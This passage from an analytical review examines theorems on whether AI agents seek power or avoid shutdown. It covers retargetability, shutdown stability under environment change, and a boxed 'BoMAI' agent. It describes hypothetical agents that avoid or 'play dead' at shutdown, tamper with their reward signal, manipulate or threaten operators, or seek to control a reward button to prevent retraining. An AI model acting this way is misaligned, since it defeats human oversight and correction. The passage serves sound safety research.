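Turner once accepted this objection but later rejected it. He argued that the agent's encodings of states and actions, together with the part of the world it interacts with, determine the MDP. In Pac-Man, for example, they determine how many "game over" states there are. The claim that being caught by the red ghost leads to five googolplex different states is therefore a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false. If it were true, a designer could write reward functions that distinguished between all those states, and most of those functions would make getting caught optimal.

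I think this reply shows that the tendencies of optimal policies are a fact about a particular agent. It does not show that they reflect anything important about the building. Engineers might have the robot's map record bay numbers to make maintenance easier, and that choice can change which action is optimal for most reward functions.

The reply also relies on a condition that simplified models often fail to meet. Turner assumes that the agent's next observation depends only on its present observation and action. This holds for Pac-Man if the encoding includes everything that matters to the game, but an encoding of a real warehouse that merges fresh pickers with exhausted ones violates the assumption and no longer determines a single MDP. The theorems still apply to the fixed model an agent plans with, but it is less clear which MDP they should apply to when a policy runs in the real building.

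### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a result of this kind doesn't require optimality, and replaces it with a condition called retargetability. The paper considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some way of shuffling the settings always turns a preference for A into a preference for B. If n different shuffles do this without producing the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

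They illustrate this with a Pac-Man player who can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two and a piece of fruit does in four, so twice as many favour staying alive. For the robot with the key, the ratio is nine to one, because a reward function that favours the bay has nine counterparts, each made by swapping the bay's reward with a different room's.

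Many procedures meet the condition. One is a simple learner that tries five opening moves in a video game, estimates the reward for each and then repeats the best. Another ignores its setting and picks a final state at random. A robot using this procedure would take the key nine times out of ten, because nine of the ten final states are rooms. It would take the key just as often if the rooms were worthless. The theorem's breadth also makes it weaker evidence about power-seeking, because an agent can meet the condition without being at all sensitive to power.

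The most useful example for simplified models is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Turner and Tadepalli consider reward functions that give points for the items a player holds at the end. An older learning algorithm called DQN never leaves the first room, whichever items earn points, so training with it is not retargetable to outcomes beyond that room. A better explorer could stay for a key when the key is worth more, and leave to find a sword when the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, which will make power-seeking more common.

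An agent trained in a simplified model can be highly retargetable among the outcomes in that model but not at all toward outcomes outside it. Different rewards could teach the warehouse scheduler to crowd its vehicles into one zone or spread them evenly, but no reward could teach it to order more vehicles. A more capable algorithm would not change this, though it might find unexpected uses for the outputs the scheduler already has.

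### Whose model the theorems are about

In an online discussion, a critic told Turner that studying optimal policies was misguided. The critic argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and would resemble a cheat sheet more than a skill. For example, the optimal policy for human reproduction might have people born knowing vast amounts of information, and we could learn nothing from it about how people behave. The critic added that a network that starts out random may settle into habits that earn reward without ever forming a long-term goal.

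Turner initially defended optimal policies as a useful simplification. He later wrote that ignoring the critic had been a serious error. He still thought the theorems offered interesting insights, but about goals inside an agent, defined over its "internal planning ontology", the concepts in which it represents and compares its plans. Turner and Tadepalli had also speculated that a highly trained agent might pursue internal goals over its own model of the environment, and that different rewards would instil different goals.

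On this view, what the agent represents when it plans matters more than the number of states in the simulator. A scheduler built from a language model might represent being switched off even if it was trained in a simulator with no off switch. Conversely, a simulator might include a detailed off switch, but a network that reacts to its inputs without planning would have no internal goal for the theorems to describe.

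Turner has since added that the environment determines only which tradeoffs an agent faces. Someone in a hallway between a room of apples and a room of bananas cannot have both fruits if the doors lock behind them, but which one they choose depends on how they make decisions. This qualifies the lesson of the divided universe. An environment can remove every opportunity to gain power over people, but an agent will not necessarily take an opportunity that exists.

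### What counting reward functions leaves out

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that these theorems provide little support for the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what the agent will pursue. Money, for example, would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even an agent that does pursue some power may not pursue enough to cause a catastrophe.

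Thorstad's "Dreamland" example resembles the one with the 99 charging bays. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave, and in each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad thinks this creates a dilemma. A sophisticated agent might regard all the states in Dreamland as more or less the same, but then the number of states isn't what matters, and the argument about shutdown also fails. If the agent would go there, people could deal with the danger by telling it about Dreamland.

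Turner's point about encodings partly resolves this. If an agent's reward function can assign a different value to every number of sheep, then Dreamland does offer it more options. But the counting has a weakness, because shuffling rewards treats each state's reward as independent of its neighbours'. A person writing a reward function would probably give 41 and 42 sheep the same value. The number of states in a simplified model can depend on what the engineers found convenient, so it is poor evidence about the goals an agent is likely to have.

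Thorstad also objects that the theorems do not account for how designers choose reward functions, which is not by shuffling values at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks they need to argue for this claim. His objection is strong for the warehouse scheduler, because its designers know that its reward comes from delivering orders. They can check whether avoiding some state helps it deliver more, without asking what most reward functions would favour.

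Other parts of his critique are less reassuring when an agent's model is simple. He imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the true moral values of these acts were shuffled, one of the bad acts would usually come out best, but that gives us no reason to expect a decent agent to choose it. However, if the agent's model merges helping and mugging into "interact with pedestrian", the agent cannot tell which one it is choosing, however good its values are.

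Thorstad similarly complains that theorists treat AI as a "wise fool", clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. An agent confined to a simplified model may be foolish enough to ignore people, but it is unlikely to be able to overpower them. His argument therefore makes a deliberate takeover by such an agent less plausible, but it doesn't make accidental harm less plausible.

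### Power over the outcomes in a small model

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards step by step. The agent in his model moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and cares only about that outcome. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Its goal is random in the sense that Tarsney assumes no prior bias towards any outcome and rules out only agents that value every outcome equally.

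If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first position. The agent may even take risks to gain power. For example, if the robot values the bay at 0.5 and its favourite room at 0.9, it should take the key despite a 40 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, because the expected value of doing so is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than 0.5.

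But most real choices close off some options while opening others, and the results for these choices are weaker. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict, for every pair, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one outcome, and chance picks evenly among the other nine. An agent in the second position can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Which position is more useful therefore depends on whether agents are easy or hard to please.

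Tarsney thinks the theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, which he considers an idealization, and perhaps impossible if people distinguish outcomes finely enough. A coarse model, which distinguishes fewer outcomes, therefore makes absolute power easier to achieve. An agent in a simulated building with ten final states might be able to reach any of them at will, which would give it absolute power within the model but almost no power in the real world.

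Tarsney points out that free information never reduces an agent's options, since the agent can always ignore it, so gathering information is another way to gain power. In a simplified model, this gives the agent a reason to learn how to reach the model's outcomes, but no reason to investigate anything that doesn't affect those outcomes.

Someone can gain power without taking it from anybody else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes a source of conflict when people want different things and refuse to give way. A model with no people in it cannot represent such a conflict, even if the agent's actions cause one in the real building.

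Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier separated the weak and strong readings of Omohundro, reached a similarly mixed conclusion in *Toy model*. He imagined a grid on which a strong agent pushes boxes onto a marked square, while weaker agents hold remote controls that can switch it off or change its goal. The grid also contains winged shoes that make an agent faster and a crystal ball that helps it predict the others. Armstrong then varied the stronger agent's goal. Even an agent that aimed only to protect the weaker ones might kill one to keep it from endangering the other. But much depended on the details of each situation, and Armstrong called the results only mildly supportive of convergence. He thought convergence is generally much stronger in richer environments, especially competitive ones.

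Armstrong argued this informally, without proving it. Turner and colleagues likewise think that more complex environments probably create stronger incentives to seek power, though they leave the question open. If they are right, simplifying a model usually weakens those incentives. But the effect depends on which details the modeller adds, as the charging bays show. A warehouse simulator with more kinds of vehicle and more routes might give the scheduler better reasons to keep vehicles in reserve, but no reason to avoid an off switch that the simulator still omitted.

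## Theorems on what survives a change of environment

The theorems on POWER describe behaviour inside a single MDP. The warehouse scheduler learns its policy in one environment and acts in another, so even a complete account of its behaviour in the simulator would not establish what it does in the building. A few mathematical results connect the two environments. The oldest concerns how well a policy scores in each, and later ones concern whether the agent shuts down.

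### Scores in two similar environments

Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002, in work on how agents can explore efficiently. It limits how far a slightly wrong model can misjudge a policy's value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two MDPs that have the same states, actions and discount factor, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest difference between their expected rewards in any state. Let ε_T be the largest difference between their next-state probabilities, added up over all the next states. Then the value of any policy differs between the two MDPs by at most

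ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

At the scheduler's discount factor of 0.99, this equals 100ε_R + 4,950ε_T. The highest possible value is 100, for an agent that earns 1 at every step. Suppose the simulator's rewards are exact, but it puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next state. Taking 0.01 from one state and adding it to another makes ε_T 0.02, so the lemma allows an error of up to 99, almost as large as the highest possible value.

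Lobel and Parr show that the lemma is too pessimistic, because it lets the misplaced probability add up over time to more than 1. Their own bound gives about 50 for the same error, and they prove that no smaller bound always holds. Their proof uses an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step in one MDP. In the other MDP, it has a small chance at each step of entering a state that it can never leave and that gives no reward. If that chance is 1 per cent, the agent's value drops from 100 to about 50. In the warehouse, that state could be a permanent breakdown that the simulator omits. Another version of the lemma, in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), averages the errors over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in the model, so errors about aisles it never uses there do not count.

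But even a tiny difference in value would not limit power-seeking, because two policies can earn almost the same total reward although one accepts shutdown and the other avoids it. For example, the robot that must choose between shutdown in the charging bay and the master key to the rooms might receive a simulated reward of 0.701 per step in the bay and 0.700 in the corridor and the best room. The best policy is then to accept shutdown. If the reward in the best room is 0.702 in the real building, no policy's value changes by more than 0.2 out of 100, by the lemma, but the best policy is now to take the key. A policy frozen after training would still accept shutdown and lose very little value, but a planner with a corrected model would take the key.

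The lemma also assumes that both environments have the same states and actions, so it applies better to a simulator with slightly inaccurate numbers than to one that has no variable for tiredness.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider shutdown directly. They begin by noting that different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its training behaviour had been consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

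Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's actions in the states it visited during training are optimal. They assume the agent learns one of these at random. They then place it in a state it never visited in training, where one action shuts it down permanently. The other actions lead to other states that are new to it, including some it can keep returning to.

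In this model, the shutdown state gives its reward only once, whereas a state that the agent can revisit gives its reward on every visit. If no reward is negative and the agent weights future rewards heavily enough, shutting down can be optimal only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than every revisitable state. Swapping its reward with that of one of those states therefore produces a reward function under which shutting down is no longer optimal. The new function is still compatible with training because the swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never visited during training.

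If there are n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that training leaves open lead the agent to avoid shutdown, by Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability argument.

The number of suitable states depends on the discount factor, because a state is suitable only if the agent's discounted number of visits to it exceeds one. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, the state meets this condition at γ = 0.99 even from 459 steps away. At γ = 0.5, it does so only from one step away.

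The result relies on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and hope others will relax. The agent must have learned a goal, and that goal must be a random draw from the compatible set. There must be finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards and a high discount factor. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The scheduler's reward violates the requirement that rewards not be negative, since every worker loses 0.01 per time step. If being off gave a reward of zero, the scheduler would do better to be off during a long enough period without orders. It could probably also return from a new situation to familiar ones, as when pickers go back to the aisles after a fire drill, and the proof does not cover that case. This gap is not necessarily reassuring, because rewarding deliveries would itself give the scheduler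 a reason to stay on and get back to work.

The scheduler's state representation is a more basic obstacle. The theorem applies only to agents that can distinguish the new situation from those they trained on and that have an action that shuts them down. The scheduler meets neither condition, because its inputs and outputs don't include an off switch.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting reward functions, arguing that rearrangements of an agent's goal matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. He directs this objection at the theorem by Turner and colleagues and expects much of it to apply to later theorems. Krakovna and Kramar have a partial answer, because an agent really could have ended up with another goal that fits its training equally well. But they still treat all rearrangements of rewards among unvisited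 states as equally likely, and their fraction depends on this assumption.

Thorstad also argues that many known cases of an agent learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests instead. He thinks a model trained on a vast amount of text is much less likely to learn the wrong goal. He may be right, but an agent trained only in a simplified environment is one of these simple systems.

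Even extensive testing may not settle which goal an agent has. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an agent guided by a world model may do in an environment where nobody has observed it. They present these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

### When shutting down carries over

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) starts instead with an agent that does shut down, and examines when it would still do so in a slightly different environment. The paper designates some states as safe, such as being off or having handed control to people, and assumes that an agent cannot leave these states once it enters them.

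They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which compares states by what can happen from them. Two states are close if every action earns nearly the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. For each action, the metric takes a weighted sum of the difference in immediate reward and the difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities. The second difference is the minimum average distance, under the same metric, that probability must move between states to turn one set into the other. The distance between two states is the largest of these sums across all actions. This definition is circular, but exactly one set of distances between the states of two MDPs satisfies it.

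Researchers needed a metric because, under the older notion of exact equivalence, slight changes in rewards or probabilities could completely change which states counted as equivalent (*Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, 2012).

Gunter and colleagues compare two whole environments by pairing each state in either one with the closest state in the other. They define the distance between the environments as the largest distance within any pair.

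Their first theorem concerns policies within ε of optimal, meaning that their value from every state is less than ε below the best policy's. Suppose all such policies in one environment reach a safe state in fewer than N steps on average, wherever they start. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, all policies within ε/2 of optimal reach one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided the safe states are "isolated". This means that every other state in the new environment is more than √δ away from the safe ones, where δ is the maximum distance the theorem allows between the two environments.

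The proof starts from the fact that similar environments give policies similar values. A policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment therefore corresponds to a policy within ε of optimal in the old environment, and that policy stops in time. Because of isolation, the agent enters the safe states with nearly the same probability in both environments, so its average stopping time increases by at most one step.

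Using the theorem requires knowing which reward function the agent nearly optimizes, and Krakovna and Kramar give reasons to doubt that training reveals this. Gunter and colleagues add that δ may be too small to be useful, and that an agent could resist shutdown for a while before stopping. Their definition of safety is also easy to satisfy. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of being shut down at each step would meet it, because it would stop after a million steps on average, but few people would call that agent safe. The distance is also slow to compute. For the scheduler's 17 million actions and only a thousand states in each environment, their worst-case formula gives more than 10²² operations.

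### Playing dead

The isolation condition excludes environments with a state that resembles shutdown but allows the agent to come back. Consider an agent that does one job and then switches off:

- **Original environment:** "job" leads to "off", and "off" leads to itself forever.
- **Altered environment:** "job" leads to "doze". At each step, "doze" leads to itself with probability 0.9999 and back to "job" with probability 0.0001.

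The job gives a reward of 1, "off" gives 0, and "doze" gives 0.0001 per step. In the altered environment, the agent does the job, dozes for about 10,000 steps on average, does the job again, and never reaches "off". With γ = 0.99, the metric can give immediate reward a weight of 0.01 and later steps a weight of 0.99, so that the largest possible distance between two states is 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. "Doze" is then only about 0.0002 from "off", because the agent usually wakes so far in the future that discounting makes waking almost irrelevant to the distance. Making the agent less likely to wake brings the two states even closer, but it still keeps returning to the job.

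Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead", and compare it to the behaviour of digital organisms in evolution experiments. In their construction, every route to "off" now leads to "doze", so no policy could reach "off", and the behaviour requires no cunning, despite its name. If both were available, an optimal agent would choose "doze" because it is worth slightly more, though a nearly optimal agent might not.

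A real building could easily contain such a state. For example, the scheduler's computer might go into standby until a nightly update wakes it. A model that treated standby and off as the same state would show the scheduler stopping permanently.

### Fixed policies on embeddings

The second theorem applies to a policy that stays the same when the environment changes, whether or not the policy is close to optimal. Gunter and colleagues intend it for language models. Each state consists of an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the input inside the network) and facts about the world that the model does not receive. An action is one token, which is a word or part of a word. The policy is the language model, and it depends only on the embedding.

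This arrangement can include unmodelled effects, because the hidden facts can influence what happens next even though the policy cannot respond to them. For example, a picker's exhaustion affects the warehouse but not the scheduler's inputs.

Here safety is the probability that the agent eventually shuts down. The environment changes when embeddings move slightly, for example because users phrase their requests differently, or when the transition probabilities change. The size of a change is the total change in transition probabilities plus a term for the movement of the embeddings. That term grows with the number of states and with how sharply the model's outputs respond to its inputs. For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

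(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states

The number λ describes how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it can still reach shutdown. If it has a one-in-ten chance of leaving them at each step, λ is 0.9, and with one safe state the multiplier is 110. A change of size 0.001 then lowers the probability of shutdown by less than 0.11. If the chance is one in a hundred, the multiplier is 10,100, and the bound for the same change is greater than 1, so it is useless.

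Playing dead is not a counterexample to this theorem, because redirecting the agent from "off" to "doze" greatly changes the transition probabilities. But the theorem applies only to environments with the same list of states, apart from small shifts in the states' embeddings, so it cannot be used to compare a five-state model with a building that has millions of states.

Gunter and colleagues expect the guarantee to weaken as language models become more capable. A better model can more easily distinguish a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart, though developers can measure that distance.

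They also expect no strong connection between seeking power in a simulation and seeking it in the world. A language model may write a character who seeks power, but the character only needs to be convincing in the text, and power is usually much easier to gain in a story. The exceptions are when the simulation is extremely realistic or the surrounding software ties the character's success to reality. By contrast, training that rewards an agent for real results gives it a reason to keep its observations accurate. Their argument is less reassuring for language models that operate tools and train on the results.

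### A missing action

It remains open whether a coarse model can be similar enough to the world it represents for these theorems to apply. An action that exists only in the world is a useful test, because the bisimulation metric that Gunter and colleagues use compares the same action in both environments. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) calls such metrics brittle because they require behaviour to match for every action. A "lax" version instead compares each action with the action in the other environment that has the most similar results.

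*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends both versions to pairs of MDPs and bounds how much a policy loses when it moves between them. It allows a mapping from each real state to a state in the model, which the scheduler's encoding provides. At γ = 0.99, the loss compared with the best policy in the new environment is at most 200 times the largest distance between a real state and the model state it maps to, plus 199 times the policy's loss in the simulator. The paper does not rescale distances to a maximum of 1, so a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 20 out of 100, even for a policy that was optimal in the simulator.

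The bound always held in tests on small random MDPs, whereas an earlier measure sometimes underestimated the loss. Tao and colleagues suggest using the metric to predict how well a policy will transfer from a simulator to the real world. They develop the theory further in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Like the simulation lemma, these bounds concern value and do not limit power-seeking.

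They also become infinite as γ approaches 1. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) addresses metrics without discounting. Such a metric might separate "doze" from "off", since the difference between them appears mostly in the distant future.

For the shutdown theorem, suppose the robot's model contains only a charging bay that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while in the real building the robot can also take a key and go straight to a room. To make the action sets match, we add a "take key" action to the model with the same effect as "comply". Every policy in the model now ends in the bay.

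If the reward for the room is 0.9, then with the same weights as before the room is 0.4 from the bay, and the two environments are also about 0.4 apart. The theorem would then require δ to be at least about 0.4, so the room would have to be at least √0.4, or about 0.63, from the bay for the bay to be isolated. If the reward is 0.51, the environments are only about 0.01 apart, but the room is 0.01 from the bay and would have to be at least about 0.1 away. No reward for the room between 0 and 1 satisfies both conditions. The theorem requires every real situation to have a close counterpart in the model, so it does not apply when the model lacks an action that leads somewhere new.

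The scheduler literally passes the test because it has the same possible outputs in the simulator and the building, but those outputs have different effects. If exhausted pickers work more slowly, deliveries fall and the metric gives a larger distance between the two environments. But if the company replaces each picker on the day they resign, with no effect on deliveries, the metric gives a distance of zero between a building where nobody resigns and one where half the pickers do. It would also give a distance of zero between a scheduler that is off and one that is still running but can never earn another reward. A coarse model can therefore be similar to the world under this metric, but only if what it leaves out has little effect on reward, and those omissions may still harm people.

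## Proofs about what an agent knows of the world outside

Leaving the outside world out of a model can hide harm, but it can also remove an agent's reasons to interfere with that world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses this second effect to design an agent that eventually performs its tasks at least as well as a person and has no use for power beyond the room it runs in. Nobody could build this agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. But the proof shows what such an agent would have to believe about the outside world and how people would have to confine it.

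### A sealed room

The agent is called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. "Myopic" means it chooses actions only for the reward they bring in the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step of the episode before the door opens. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts the next episode.

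An ordinary reward-maximizing agent with enough control over the world could set its own reward to the maximum and stop anyone from changing it back. Cohen and colleagues expect AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, to end up doing this. BoMAI could also persuade its operator to work for it outside, but the episode's rewards would be fixed by the time the operator left. If an episode has 100 steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.6 at each, persuading the operator to leave after step 40 reduces the total from 60 to 24, whatever the operator does next.

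The room removes BoMAI's reason to seek outside power, but BoMAI still has real-world influence because the operator eventually leaves and may act on what it printed. BoMAI is rewarded for convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize errors. It could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this threat weak because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

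Short episodes do not isolate the warehouse scheduler in this way, because a working warehouse has no equivalent of the sealed door. An assignment that blocks an aisle can affect deliveries a few minutes later, within the same 80 orders.

### What the agent has to believe

The room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI chooses actions using its world model. If the model wrongly predicted that money in a bank account would raise the current episode's reward, BoMAI would try to get money. So BoMAI must also learn that outside power is useless.

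BoMAI starts with an enormous set of candidate models, each with a starting weight. Each model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history and action. After every step, BoMAI multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. At the start of an episode, it takes the model with the highest weight and follows the policy that, according to that model, earns the most reward in that episode.

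In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor, and it becomes rare over time because the prior contains finite uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get, and that its predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's.

Even a model that accurate can still be wrong about actions nobody has tried. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, where something could alter them after the episode. In one candidate model, the reward is the number the operator types, and in another, it is the number in the memory cell. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the entire history equally well. But the second implies that BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later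 rewrites the cell.

### Penalizing models that track the outside world

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favouring models in which the outside world does not change during an episode. Each candidate is a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has one unlimited working tape, which it can use only between episodes, and one with ℓ cells, which it can also use during them. A model can therefore update its representation of the outside world between episodes without needing a larger ℓ. But if the rewards depend on what the operator will do after leaving, the model has to compute that before the episode ends, using the short tape.

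A model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of cells the model needs. Suppose two models fit the history equally well and are otherwise alike, but the one in which tampering earns more reward needs ten more cells. If β is 1/2, that model starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. If β is 1/10, it starts with one ten-billionth. As long as the two models make the same predictions, further experience multiplies both weights by the same amount, so their ratio doesn't change. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) extends the penalty to the machine's internal states, and doubling their number reduces the weight as much as adding one cell.

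This gives BoMAI a simplified world model on purpose. A sufficiently advanced BoMAI would still infer that an outside world exists, but it would model that world as frozen while choosing what to do.

The penalty works only if the dangerous models need more memory. Cohen and colleagues call a model "benign" if its rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The number the operator types is such a feature. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that any non-benign model that is accurate enough about the policy BoMAI follows uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. Intuitively, such a model has to represent the room and some of the outside world, while the accurate model has to represent only the room. But the assumption also has to cover models whose rewards correspond to nothing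 recognizable, since those are not benign either, and the intuition gives less reason to expect those models to use more memory.

The 2021 paper looks for evidence in a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple training environments. For each of ten environments, the authors took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. Larger environments generally went with wider networks. The widest layer had 8 units for an environment described by three numbers, and 400 and 1,600 units for two environments described by 24 numbers. The authors say this does not settle the matter, and the support is thin because the comparison is between unrelated tasks solved by different programmers. The assumption concerns one environment contained in another, and the authors found no data on that.

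### What "asymptotically" leaves open

Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that there is probably some episode after which BoMAI always plans with a benign model. They can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by making β small enough. The theorem also requires the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the candidates, the room to leak nothing, and the computer to be free of tampering.

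The theorem does not give the number of that episode, which could be the tenth or the ten-billionth. Until then, BoMAI may plan with a model in which gaining outside power increases its reward. Making β smaller penalizes memory use more harshly, but it may not shorten the wait. The true model also uses memory, so its starting weight falls too, and BoMAI may need more evidence before adopting it.

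Experience also corrects some errors more reliably than others. BoMAI may never try an action if its model wrongly predicts a low reward, and so may never discover the error, whereas it will try an action with a wrongly predicted high reward and learn from the result. The second error is the dangerous one when the action is an attempt to gain power outside, because the attempt could do harm even if it earned no reward. A result about BoMAI's behavior in the limit is compatible with any finite number of such attempts.

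Cohen and colleagues offer an informal answer, which they call hand-waving. The episodes in which a mentor chooses the actions could quickly teach BoMAI that it gets no more reward once the door opens. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so they expect it to learn about the reward long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans about that world. The argument depends on BoMAI learning the two things in that order, which is plausible for an agent that starts out knowing nothing.

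### Tampering with the source of reward

Two of the same researchers later argued that an advanced agent without such a room would be dangerous. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must infer what people want from its rewards. A large reward may mean that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may instead conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and no observation can refute this.

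Cohen explains the problem with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent could be maximizing the number on the box or the number that reaches it from the camera. It could test the difference by holding a card marked "1" in front of the lens. If its reward rises, it has a reason to keep the card there and stop people from removing it.

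The argument that this ends in catastrophe uses six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on the result.
3. It is not strongly biased against the hypothesis that its reward is the signal itself.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough action set can probably manage it.
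6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win, including a contest with people over resources.

Most of these assumptions fail for a program that only plays chess. Its programmers can supply the rules as code, so it has no unknown environment to form hypotheses about and gains nothing from experiments. No chess move tests where the reward comes from, and a few dozen legal moves are not a rich action set. The program may well beat every human opponent, as the sixth assumption requires, but only at chess.

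Cohen himself expects the third assumption to fail for an agent that has only ever seen chess boards. The hypothesis "the world is a chess board, and reward comes from winning" is short. The rival hypothesis is longer because it has to describe the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. An agent that prefers simpler models would need strong evidence to adopt the longer one, and games of chess don't provide any.

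A scheduler frozen after training is similar in most respects, since it no longer learns and cannot run tests. The fifth assumption is harder to dismiss, because the scheduler's outputs direct people around a building and nobody can prove what a long series of outputs could cause. But a scheduler with no hypothesis about its reward has no reason to look for such a series.

BoMAI avoids the argument differently. The sealed room is meant to let its designers show that tampering is impossible, which addresses the fifth assumption. Short episodes weaken the fourth assumption because each experiment takes up a larger share of the agent's time. A ten-step test takes up a tenth of a 100-step episode, but almost none of a million-step plan.

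### Whether trained agents pursue reward

The tampering argument depends on the agent choosing actions for the reward it expects from them. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, deny that training has to produce such an agent. They argue that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and that the agent need not want reward. In an online discussion, a defender of this view gave the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses them because taking them would change what he cares about.

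Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then do that, which amounts to pursuing reward deliberately. An agent that had learned this strategy would probably find that it also works outside games. The reply is convincing for agents that must keep discovering new sources of reward. It doesn't apply to an agent with one fixed task, and Cohen accepts that a chess agent could earn very high reward by trying to win at chess, without considering reward itself. The two sides therefore disagree little about an agent that never leaves a single simple game.

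They do disagree about more capable agents, but Turner and Pope's view on that question is not entirely reassuring. Pope has said that an AI with no interest in reward might still want control of the reward button, to stop further training from changing its values. That would be the kind of power-seeking Omohundro predicted, and it would require the AI to know that the button exists.

### How much a successful agent must know

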